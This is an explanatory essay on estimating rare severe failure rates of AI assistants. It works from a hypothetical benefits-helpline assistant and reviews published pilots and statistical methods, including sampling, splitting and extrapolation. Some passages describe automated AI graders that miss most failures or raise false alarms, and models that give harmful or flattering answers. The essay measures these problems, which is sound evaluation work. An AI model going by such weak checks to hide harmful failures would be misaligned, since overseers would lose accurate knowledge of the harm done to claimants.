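Averages can also rank models much as tail measures do. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and calculated each model's average risk score and its CVaR for the worst 5% of prompts. They report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their main results contain no such pair. Apart from a pair of weaker models, the two with the closest averages scored 0.46 and 0.45, with CVaRs of 3.50 and 3.78. Ranking all 11 models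 by CVaR instead of the average swaps only these two.

That agreement may not extend to failures too rare to show up in 901 prompts.

The office can also use expected harm to compare the assistant with the alternative, which it cannot do by measuring only the assistant's worst failures. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested. If the helpline assistant causes 100 missed deadlines a month but prevents 500 among people who would not have got through by phone, claimants as a whole are better off with it.

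The office can report severe failures separately, alongside its average score. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) argues that safety measures should relate how severe a behaviour is to how likely it is, given the distribution of inputs. After a pilot with no missed deadlines, the office could report that result with the 99% accuracy and the roughly 50 wrong opening times, and add that the pilot does not rule out as many as 600 missed deadlines a month.

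## What a short pilot can and cannot show

The bound of 600 missed deadlines a month, or 6 in 10,000 conversations, applies only to an ideal pilot. The zero-failure formula behind it assumes that the conversations are independent, that somebody checks all of them and recognises every failure, and that neither the assistant nor its users change after the trial. An eight-week pilot with 200 users is unlikely to meet all of these conditions, and each unmet condition raises the bound.

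### Many conversations from few people

The 200 users hold an average of 25 conversations each. A claimant who asks about her rent in week one will probably have the same landlord, partner and income in week five. If the assistant handles her case correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the office learns less from her 25 conversations than it would from 25 conversations with different people.

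Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For a rare failure, ρ is roughly the chance that another conversation with the same user also fails, given that one has failed. If each user holds b conversations, the design effect is

1 + (b − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of independent conversations that would provide about as much evidence as the actual sample. It equals the number of conversations divided by the design effect. With b = 25 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 8.2, so the 5,000 conversations count as about 610. The upper bound rises to 3/610, or about 1 in 200. At that rate, there would be 4,900 missed deadlines a month.

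The 0.3 is an assumption, and the office cannot check it with a pilot that has no failures. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues describe the same problem with a dental treatment in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (2017). Across three trials, 2,424 children received 10,249 applications of fluoride varnish, and the researchers attributed no reactions to it. They could not estimate ρ from zero events, so they reported an upper bound on the reaction rate for each of three values of ρ. The bound was 0.035% if a child's treatments were independent (ρ = 0), 0.092% at ρ = 0.5 and 0.148% at ρ = 1.

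The children had only about four treatments each, so the bound rose about fourfold at most. For the helpline, the same three values of ρ give bounds of 600, 7,800 and 15,000 missed deadlines a month. Some medical reviewers assume a much lower ρ when a trial does not report it. The protocol for the review *Glycaemic control for patients with severe acute brain injury* uses 0.1, which would put the helpline's bound at about 2,000.

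The design effect is only an approximation for rare failures, because it describes how clustering widens the uncertainty of an average. Two assistants with the same ρ can have different bounds after a clean pilot. If one puts only a few claimants at risk and fails each of them in 30% of their conversations, its bound is about 1 in 220. If 30% of the other's failures affect claimants whom it fails every time, and the rest occur at random, its bound is about 1 in 1,200. These are the two extremes for ρ = 0.3 with 25 conversations per user, so the design effect is slightly too cautious here.

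Uneven use makes matters worse. If 20 enthusiasts held half of the conversations, the effective sample size would fall from 610 to about 230.

### How many transcripts people read

If reviewers read only 250 of the 5,000 transcripts and find no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. At a million conversations a month, that means up to 12,000 missed deadlines a month. The other 4,750 conversations don't lower this bound unless some other check covers them.

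Clustering matters much less at this size, as long as the reviewers spread their reading across users. Reading one or two transcripts from each of the 200 users gives a design effect of only about 1.1.

Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals, run by the company Doctronic, started with a review of this size. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians would review the system's output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no dangerous decisions, the upper bound on the rate of such decisions would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. In the second phase, the company plans to check 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

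In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. After a second physician reviewed the cases the first had not approved, the share that at least one physician considered appropriate rose to 97%. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Disagreements between the physicians also make it hard to say what counts as a failure.

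### Missed failures and false alarms

A grader can read a transcript and miss the failure in it. If the grader catches a share s of failures, a conversation produces a recorded failure with probability s × p, so the office needs 1/s times as many conversations for the same bound. If the grader catches half of the failures, the office needs 60,000 conversations instead of 30,000 to rule out a rate of one in 10,000, and the clean pilot's upper bound doubles to 1,200 missed deadlines a month.

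Automated graders can catch far fewer than half of failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that judged the conversations of agents handling customers' transactions, and reported that it caught 18% to 22% of failure patterns. With s at 0.2, the office would need 150,000 conversations, and the pilot's bound would be 3,000 a month. The paper adds that when such a judge reports no failures, nobody can bound the true rate without independent data from people. The 3,000 figure depends on knowing s, which the office can learn only by testing the grader on failures that people have already identified.

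*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, did this with 21 automated graders. Its team assembled 570 artificial examples of blatant failures, between 12 and 79 for each grader. The graders caught every example after the team adjusted them. For the grader with only 12 examples, the 95% interval for the catch rate still extends down to 73.5%. The helpline's failure would be harder to catch than a blatant one, because "you don't qualify" looks like competent advice unless the grader works through the claimant's circumstances.

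Graders also flag sound conversations. If f is the share of sound conversations that a grader wrongly flags, the share of all conversations that it flags is

s × p + f × (1 − p)

In a million conversations with a failure rate of one in 10,000, a grader that catches every failure but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags 100 failures and about 1,000 sound conversations. An office that reported the flagged share as the failure rate would overstate it about 11-fold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that, for rare violations, false alarms distort the measured rate more than missed cases do.

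Analysts can solve the equation for p, a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

The correction works well for common failures, but when failures are rare, a small error in f can change the result greatly. With a flagged share of 0.11%, an s of 1 and an f of 0.1%, the formula gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. With an f of 0.09%, the answer doubles, and with an f of 0.11%, it falls to zero. A pilot of 5,000 conversations produces only about five false alarms, far too few to measure f that closely.

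During the pilot, the office can have someone read every flagged conversation, since it should expect only five or six. If such a grader flagged nothing, the office should suspect that the grader is faulty, because a grader expected to raise five false alarms would raise none less than 1% of the time. After release, someone would have to read about 1,100 conversations a month to check every flag.

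False alarms took up much of the MagicSchool team's time. Its graders recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and a second model did not corroborate 94% of them. On a benchmark of 2,482 cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags were real. The team then had most graders flag an answer only if it failed every one of several repeated runs, and told many of them to pass judgment calls. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags on the same benchmark were real.

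Requiring unanimous runs can also increase the number of missed failures. A grader that catches a subtle failure in 80% of runs would catch it in all five independent runs only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues guarded against this with blatant examples, which do not test whether graders catch subtle failures. Their graders could also change without warning. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of them, the measured pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not changed.

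### Harm, trust and updates over eight weeks

The office may not learn of a missed deadline until long after the conversation. Suppose it relies on complaints, and every wronged claimant complains exactly four weeks later. By the end of week eight, the office could have received complaints about only the first 2,500 conversations, so its bound is 1,200 missed deadlines a month instead of 600. If complaints take three months, an eight-week pilot will end before the first one arrives.

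The office could phone users after the pilot, but some will not answer. Staff in the fluoride trials reached a parent after 83% of treatments, and Garcia and colleagues' lowest bound matches those 8,548 follow-ups, not the 10,249 treatments. People who are hard to reach may also be more likely to have been harmed, for instance if they lost a benefit and then their home.

Claimants may trust the assistant more over time. A missed deadline requires both bad advice and a claimant who follows it. If the assistant gives the bad advice once in 5,000 conversations and half of claimants follow it, one conversation in 10,000 ends in a missed deadline. If 80% later follow it, missed deadlines rise from 100 to 160 a month even though the assistant hasn't changed. The office can avoid this problem by counting bad advice whether or not anyone acted on it.

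Two earlier pilots give some reason to expect such trust. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that in the first test of GOV.UK Chat, some users dismissed or underestimated the risk of wrong answers because they trusted the GOV.UK name. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients in a hospital pilot had more favourable attitudes to AI after using a diagnostic chatbot. Neither result shows whether people check answers less often after months of use.

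The assistant will probably change as well. After each update, as with the rewritten instructions in week six, only later conversations are direct evidence about the current version. The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to switch to new models as they become available, and treats these upgrades as part of running the service. A pilot's bound then applies to a model that the public may use for only a few months.

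### Pilots of three sizes

The table gives the failure rate at which a pilot has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. If the pilot shows none, that rate is also the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate. Each user holds 25 conversations. The first row is the ideal pilot, and each later row changes one of its conditions.

| Condition | 500 conversations, 20 users | 5,000 conversations, 200 users | 50,000 conversations, 2,000 users |
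|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal pilot | 1 in 170 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Grader catches half of the failures | 1 in 84 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| Conversations from one user are alike (ρ = 0.3) | 1 in 21 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Staff read one transcript in 20 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 84 | 1 in 830 |

Even an ideal pilot of 500 conversations has only a 5% chance of showing the helpline's one-in-10,000 failure. With 5,000 conversations, the chance is 39%, and with 50,000 it is 99%.

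The last column assumes 2,000 users. If the office instead kept its 200 users and ran the pilot ten times as long, the effective sample size at ρ = 0.3 would rise only from 610 to about 660. More conversations with the same users could never raise it above 667, which is 200 divided by 0.3. The office would learn far more by recruiting new users.

The conditions can also occur together. If staff read 250 transcripts and notice half of the failures in them, the bound is 2.4%, or 24,000 missed deadlines a month.

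### Three published pilots

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends that when a study reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The answers differ greatly between three recent pilots. GOV.UK Chat's app pilot covered public services. Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes a patient's medical history before an appointment and suggests possible diagnoses. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, which warns clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi about possible errors.

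| Pilot | Users | Length | Interactions | Record of harm or error | Upper bound if none occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat app | 641 people | 4 weeks | 2,670 questions, 1,338 answers reviewed | Review of answer quality | 1 in 450 answers |
| AMIE | 100 patients | April to November 2025 | 100 chats | Physician watching live | 1 in 34 chats |
| AI Consult | 57 clinicians | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 20,589 visits with the tool | Safety reports from staff | 1 in 6,900 visits |

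The GOV.UK bound is hypothetical, because Government Digital Service reports overall accuracy, not a count of severe failures. Its latest accuracy figure is 90%. If that applied to the reviewed answers, about 130 were inaccurate, often because the assistant answered only part of a question. This group would include answers that left out a deadline as well as answers that left out something trivial. Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users when the assistant fully launched in May 2026. If each user asked one question, a rate of 1 in 450 would produce about 1,250 severely wrong answers.

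AMIE had the closest supervision. A physician watched every chat and could interrupt it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the chat might lead to clinical harm. No physician needed to. The upper bound on the interruption rate is still 3%, or about 1,200 interruptions if each of the clinic's roughly 40,000 patients used the chatbot once.

The lack of interruptions does not rule out errors, because the physicians could correct mistakes with the patient immediately after the conversation. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the study could not show what happens when nobody corrects them. Brodeur and colleagues based the sample size on what the clinic could manage and on earlier studies with actors, and they present the work as a feasibility study.

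AI Consult has the lowest bound by far, but its record of harm depended on staff noticing and reporting problems. They filed 12 reports across the nearly 40,000 visits, seven of them about visits with the tool. Reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not actively caused harm in any of them. But independent physicians also rated a random sample of visits, and the study's figures imply that they found a treatment error in roughly half, with or without the tool. Most of those errors may have done no lasting damage, but the gap suggests that safety reports miss most of what goes wrong.

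The upper bound also depends on how harm is defined. In three of the seven reports, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, such as when a clinician prescribed a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. Counting these as failures raises the upper bound from 1.5 to 3.8 in 10,000 visits. In another case, an infant died after the tool issued several urgent warnings. The clinician may never have seen them, because the system did not reliably display alerts at that stage. The reviewers counted this as a death the tool might have prevented, not one it caused.

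The other evidence had weaknesses too. Only about 38% of patients answered a follow-up call eight days after their visit. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair by the usual statistical standard. The 57 clinicians averaged about 360 visits each with the tool. With clusters that large, even a ρ of 0.01 gives a design effect of 4.6 and raises the bound from 1 in 6,900 to about 1 in 1,500.

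OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis. In an earlier audit, Penda's staff checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, which helped give Penda the confidence to expand the project. That result alone is consistent with unsafe advice in up to 3% of cases.

### How drug trials compare

Drug regulators have long accepted that trials before approval will miss rare harms. The guideline E1 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out the numbers of people that companies should normally study:

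| Exposure to the drug | People | Upper bound if none has the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, including short-term | About 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Six months | 300–600 | 1%–0.5% |
| One year | 100 | 3% |

The guideline gives the 3% figure. Under the guideline, trials are expected to describe reactions that affect about 1% of patients within three months, but not those that affect fewer than one in 1,000. Among 1,500 people, there is a 78% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one in 1,000. The agency still lists the guideline as current on its page *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

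These numbers count people, not doses. Counted the same way, the helpline pilot has 200 people, each followed for at most eight weeks, so it would fall short of all three groups. Its upper bound on the share of users who come to harm during the pilot would be 1.5%. The guideline includes the one-year group because some harms appear late or grow worse over time, even though most reactions first appear within a few months.

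The standard numbers have exceptions that would make sense for AI pilots. Under the guideline, a trial should include more patients when similar drugs have caused a specific serious reaction, or when the benefit is small or uncertain. An office would likewise have reason to run a larger pilot if it knew that another benefits assistant had wrongly turned people away. According to the guideline, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required companies to monitor a drug after approval. Monitoring for harm after release makes a small trial easier to defend.

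Drug regulators also use the rule of three when a reaction first appears after approval. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance for companies to estimate the reaction's frequency from the number of trial patients who did not have it, rather than from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. If none of 1,500 trial patients had the reaction, it would be recorded as affecting up to one in 500. According to the article, this can make a reaction look more common than it is.

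A drug's ingredients stay the same after approval, but the provider of an AI assistant can replace its model after a pilot, and the pilot's results may then no longer apply. However, the assistant's conversations leave transcripts, so an office can search them for bad advice instead of waiting for someone to be harmed.

### What pilots find well

A short pilot is a good way to find common failures. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong opening time in one conversation in 100. Even if the 5,000 conversations count as only 610, there is a 99.8% chance that the error appears at least once. Staff who read 250 transcripts have a 92% chance of seeing it.

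Pilots also reveal faults that appear only in live use. When Penda's staff watched clinicians work, they found the tool was often too slow to help, because its response time rose sharply as more people used it at once. Testing before the pilot had not revealed this. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after patients had gone to collect their medicine, when a warning could no longer change the prescription. Penda coached them to record each visit as it happened.

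Users ask for things that designers did not plan for. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, which GOV.UK Chat cannot do. Others asked questions too ambiguous for the assistant to answer, so the team had it ask clarifying questions. Early pilots had also pointed to weaknesses in accuracy and safety, and the developers responded by defining six criteria for judging answers.

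A pilot with a comparison group can also measure benefits, if the errors it is meant to reduce are common. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians, and after the first month they made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues. The rated sample of 5,666 visits was large enough to detect those differences because the errors were common, with treatment errors occurring in about half of visits. It would have been far too small to compare rates of severe harm.

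## Testing failure-prone cases more often and correcting for it

Most of a pilot's conversations provide little evidence about severe failures because the claimants were never at risk. If the office has some idea who is at risk, it can test those cases far more often than they occur in real use and then correct the result for the oversampling.

Suppose claimants within a week of a deadline account for 1% of conversations but 90% of severe failures. If the overall rate is one severe failure in 10,000 conversations, the assistant fails severely in 0.9% of conversations with this group. If the office draws 5,000 test conversations at random from the group, it should expect 45 severe failures, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary pilot.

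The 0.9% failure rate applies only to claimants near a deadline. The office multiplies it by their share of use to get their contribution to the overall rate, which is 0.009%, or 90 missed deadlines a month. This estimate is based on 45 failures, so its relative standard error is about 15%. Measuring the group's contribution that precisely from ordinary traffic would take about 500,000 conversations.

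Statisticians call this method stratified sampling. Testers divide real use into groups, sample each group separately and add up the results:

p̂ = w₁ × k₁/n₁ + w₂ × k₂/n₂ + …

Here w is a group's share of real use, n is the number of tests the group gets, and k is the number that fail. An error in w changes the group's estimated failures by the same proportion. If claimants near a deadline actually account for 2% of conversations, the same 45 failures imply 180 missed deadlines a month instead of 90.

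The other 10 missed deadlines a month start with bad advice to claimants who are further from a deadline, and the 5,000 tests include none of these people. For them, the office still has only its pilot, which found no failures but is consistent with up to 600 missed deadlines a month. The extra tests narrowed the range only for claimants near a deadline, where the exact bound is about 115 a month.

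### How to divide the tests

The office may want to estimate the overall rate from a single set of 5,000 tests. The result depends on how it divides them:

| Share of tests on claimants near a deadline | Expected failures | Relative standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in real use | 0.5 | 141% |
| 23% | 10 | 58% |
| 50% | 23 | 66% |
| 90% | 41 | 141% |
| 100% | 45 | No overall estimate |

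Finding more failures does not always give a better estimate. If the office runs 90% of its tests on claimants near a deadline, it finds about 41 failures. But its overall estimate is no more precise than one from an ordinary sample, because the remaining 500 tests have to represent 99% of real use.

The best split gives each group a number of tests proportional to w × √(r(1 − r)), where r is the group's failure rate. For the helpline, that puts 23% of the tests on claimants near a deadline. Measuring the overall rate with a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 167,000 tests instead of a million. This is a sixfold reduction, compared with a hundredfold one for the group alone. The formula requires the failure rates the office is trying to measure, so in practice the office would start from a guess and adjust it.

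### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the same correction from groups to individual cases. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), summing over all n tests

where f is 1 if the test fails and 0 if it passes. The ratio P/Q is the weight of the test. If the office spends half of its tests on claimants near a deadline, each failure in that group has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. A failure with anyone else has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true rate, provided that Q gives some chance to every case that can fail.

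The ideal sampling distribution, as Kim and colleagues give it, is

Q*(x) = P(x) × q(x)/p

where q(x) is the chance that case x fails. If every case either always fails or never does, each test drawn from Q* is a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single test would give the right answer. But nobody can construct Q* without already knowing p and where the failures are. Practical methods therefore look for an approximation. When cases fail only some of the time, the best distribution uses the square root of q(x) instead, which is why the office's best split is less lopsided than the failures themselves.

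A poor approximation can be worse than ordinary sampling. If half of the 5,000 tests are on claimants near a deadline, there is a 97.5% chance that the other half will contain no failures. The estimate then averages about 90 missed deadlines a month, which is slightly low. If one failure does turn up in the other half, it adds 396 a month to the estimate. If 99% of the tests are on claimants near a deadline, a failure among the remaining tests is much less likely but would add 19,800.

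A sampling distribution can produce many failures and still miss the kinds that matter most in real use. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. The resulting estimate is either far too low or varies widely between runs because a few samples have enormous weights.

A common check on the weights is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If the office finds 22 failures with a weight of 0.02 each and then one with a weight of 1.98, the effective sample size falls from 22 to about 1.5. The check can detect unstable weights in this way, but not a kind of failure that the sample missed entirely.

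Testers can limit the weights by drawing some tests from ordinary use, P. If a fraction λ of the tests comes from P, no weight can exceed 1/λ. If the office drew 10% of its tests from ordinary traffic, no failure would get a weight above 10.

### Learning which questions fail

The office chose its failure-prone group by guesswork. Kim and colleagues instead used an algorithm, the cross-entropy method, to find failure-prone versions of their maths questions. It works in rounds:

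1. Draw a batch of questions. In the first round, every name, object and number is equally likely.
2. Keep the questions that the model gets wrong, and weight each by P/Q.
3. For each variable in the question, calculate the weighted share of failures in which each value appears.
4. Move the sampling distribution a tenth of the way towards those shares, and repeat for ten rounds in total.
5. Mix in some ordinary sampling, and estimate the failure rate with the weighted formula.

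One cup of water accounts for 86% of Qwen's failures on the recipe question but appears in one question in 15 at the start. If every round measured each value's share of the failures accurately, one cup would appear in about 58% of questions after ten rounds.

Kim and colleagues measured the saving by how many times more questions plain sampling needs for an equally narrow confidence interval. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a question about harvesting fruit, when they took the majority answer from 16 attempts. With four attempts, the saving on that question almost disappeared. For the other combinations of model and question, the saving ranged from none to about 17-fold. Majority voting helps the method by concentrating the failures, so the saving should be smaller for a helpline that gives single answers.

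Even a modest saving makes it easier to compare models that look equally good on a benchmark. A model with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 errors in a million questions, while one with 99.999% accuracy makes 10. The first model fails 100 times as often, although the scores differ by only about 0.1 percentage points.

On the maths question that Kim and colleagues used to compare two models, Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. Gemini's failure rate was between theirs, at 0.0328%, so all three were more than 99.9% accurate. This ranking applies only to that question. On another, about rolling dice, Gemini failed on 0.3% of versions, gpt-oss-20b on 2.6% and Qwen on 7.2%.

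The method cannot make progress until it finds a failure, because the algorithm leaves the sampling distribution unchanged after a round without one. Kim and colleagues therefore left out the nine combinations of model and question that produced no failures in 100,000 questions. For these, they could give only an upper bound of about five failures in a million, at 99% confidence. They got that bound by drawing repeatedly on stored answers rather than collecting a million new ones.

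The reported savings therefore come from cases where failures were common enough to find. An office that started with ordinary conversations would need 10,000 on average to find its first severe failure. By then it would have done much of the testing the method is supposed to avoid.

Kim and colleagues also had two advantages that the office would lack. They knew P exactly, because they had made every version of a question equally likely. Nobody knows the probability that a claimant will type a particular message, so the office would have to use groups whose shares it can count. They also knew the true failure rates closely enough to check their confidence intervals, and they reported savings only for settings where about 99% of the intervals contained the true rate. The office could not make that check, because it would have only one estimate and no reference value.

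### Sampling answers instead of questions

The probabilities are easier to obtain for a model's answers than for users' messages, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Angell and colleagues used these probabilities to estimate how often a model answers a fixed prompt harmfully. They drew answers from a related model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the related one.

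On harmful requests, these estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues report that 500 answers were enough to estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000, although 500 ordinary answers would rarely contain a failure. The method also did better than ordinary sampling on leading but harmless questions, especially for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

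Long answers make the weights hard to control, because each weight is a product over all the tokens. If the original model gives every token a probability just 1% higher than the related model does, the weight of a 500-token answer is about 145. Angell and colleagues limited the weights by mixing the two models' probabilities. They also compared many candidate sampling models on a tenth of the prompts and picked the one closest to the ideal distribution.

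They could check the method only at rates that ordinary sampling can also measure. Their comparison left out every prompt that produced no failures in 10,000 ordinary answers, so it provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a benefits office that rents its assistant from a provider will not have. Reweighting does not correct the grader's mistakes either.

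### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Another approach, called splitting, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Its probability is then a product:

p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

One conversation in 100 involves a separated couple who share a tenancy. Suppose the assistant wrongly counts the former partner's income in a tenth of these conversations, and tells the claimant not to apply in a tenth of those. Multiplying the three rates gives the same rate of bad advice as before, one in 10,000.

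The office could run 1,000 tests at each stage, starting each later test from a saved conversation that had reached the stage before. It would expect 10 conversations to pass the first stage, 100 the second and 100 the third. If all the tests were independent, the product of the three proportions would have a relative standard error of about 34%. Ordinary sampling would need about 85,000 conversations for the same precision. The true advantage would be smaller, because 1,000 continuations of the same 10 conversations have a lot in common.

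*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this idea to answers that a model is still writing. The model starts many answers at once, each with an equal weight. At set points, the algorithm sorts the unfinished answers into groups that seem to be developing in similar ways. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

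For example, suppose two out of 100 unfinished answers look likely to go wrong. Each answer has a weight of 0.01, so these two have a combined weight of 0.02. The algorithm could turn them into 50 copies with a weight of 0.0004 each, and reduce the other 98 to 50 with a weight of 0.0196 each. The model then continues all 100. At the end, the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that failed.

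Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the algorithm forms the groups, but the choice of groups greatly affects its precision. They tested the method on a small story-writing model, using a prompt for which about one story in 80,000 was toxic. The best version was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The algorithm was only 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when it grouped unfinished stories solely by how toxic they already were, and 0.18 times as efficient when it grouped them at random.

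Even the best version's estimates varied between runs by more than the failure rate itself. Its clearest advantage was that only about 3% of its runs gave an estimate of zero, whereas ordinary sampling with the same number of stories (14,336) would find no failures in 84% of runs. Liu and colleagues report that its average estimate was within 4.2% of the reference value, but that value came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million and could easily be off by 28%.

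They ran Angell and colleagues' method on the same prompt. Judging by how much its estimates varied, it was only about 0.6 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, far short of a 10- to 20-fold gain in efficiency. One test with a single prompt on a very small model is not enough to overturn the original result, but it suggests that the gain depends heavily on the prompt and the model.

The weighted ensemble also has an advantage when the definition of a failure changes. On a second prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure and reused their existing stories. The weighted ensemble's best estimates stayed within about 3% of the reference values. At the lowest threshold, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because it had concentrated on failures under the original definition. The benefits office could face the same problem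 if it decided halfway through testing that leaving out a deadline also counts as severe.

### When estimates are exactly zero

In safety work, underestimating a failure rate and overestimating it are not equally harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the best estimation method can depend on which error does more harm.

They used a test that Wu and Hilton introduced in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The task is to estimate how often a particular token will be the model's most probable next token on random inputs. The models are tiny, with one to four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run about 4.3 billion random inputs to find reference values. The rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. At the lowest rate, a token would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion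 runs, so even the reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain.

Parulekar and Liu compared three kinds of method. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their rates as zero. A second method, which recombines parts of the model's internal state, avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method, which uses splitting on the internal state, gave estimates that were closest to the reference values on average but more scattered.

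To score the methods, they used a loss function that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, it is

loss = ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrating from t = p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has about the same loss as one ten times too high when α = 1.5, and nearly five times the loss when α = 2.

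When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting had the lowest loss on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, the method that overestimates did best. The benefits office might prefer that method when deciding if the assistant is safe to release, because an underestimate could lead to people losing their benefits. It would want the less biased method when deciding how many advisers to hire to correct mistakes.

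### Measuring a model that fails more often

The methods so far work poorly when a failure is so rare that the search never finds an example. One solution is to learn from a related system in which the failure is common. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues used the failures of less robust versions of an agent to predict where the final version would fail, both in simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid robot.

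Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a separate model to serve as the sampling distribution. The training doesn't need examples of the failure, but it needs a signal that shows whether the model is getting closer to one. As the failure becomes more common, the method monitors the effective sample size and holds the model closer to the original if the importance weights become unstable.

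Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. One set of events consisted of appearances of particular tokens. For those with rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training it required.

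That figure is not comparable with a 10-fold saving at one in 10,000, because ordinary sampling needs ten times as many samples to find a failure that is ten times rarer. The estimates were also rough. For events rarer than one in 10 million, estimates from 128 samples on the smaller model were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate in 95% of runs, averaged over events. If the true rate were one in 10 million, the estimate would usually fall between one in 160 million and one in 630,000, which would still be enough to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

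*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, by Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), addresses how to measure a failure's rate after fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) to make a failure rarer. In the paper's main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without its running time revealing anything about them. The unsafe answer is an ordinary equality test. A sample of 2,000 answers typically contains no unsafe ones, either before or after fine-tuning, so counting failures cannot show whether the fine-tuning helped.

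ALE places the fine-tuned model and the original on a scale that continues to models that fail more often. It measures the failure rate at a point where failures are common, then follows the trend back. If s is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate and d is the distance back along the scale, then

ln(rate in the target model) ≈ ln(measured rate) − s × d

In the example, 1,024 answers from one failure-prone model contained 124 failures. The method gets the slope from the token probabilities of those failures, so nobody has to label answers from a second model. A scan of the scale, which needs no labelled answers, shows where to measure.

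For 37 of 41 test targets, ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, and the median ratio between the two was close to one. With about 1,000 labelled answers, ALE could estimate failure rates as low as about one in 100,000. Measuring a rate that low directly can take hundreds of thousands of labelled answers. If an estimate of 100 missed deadlines a month were as accurate as these, the true figure would usually be between about 33 and 300. That is a much narrower range than the clean pilot's zero to 600.

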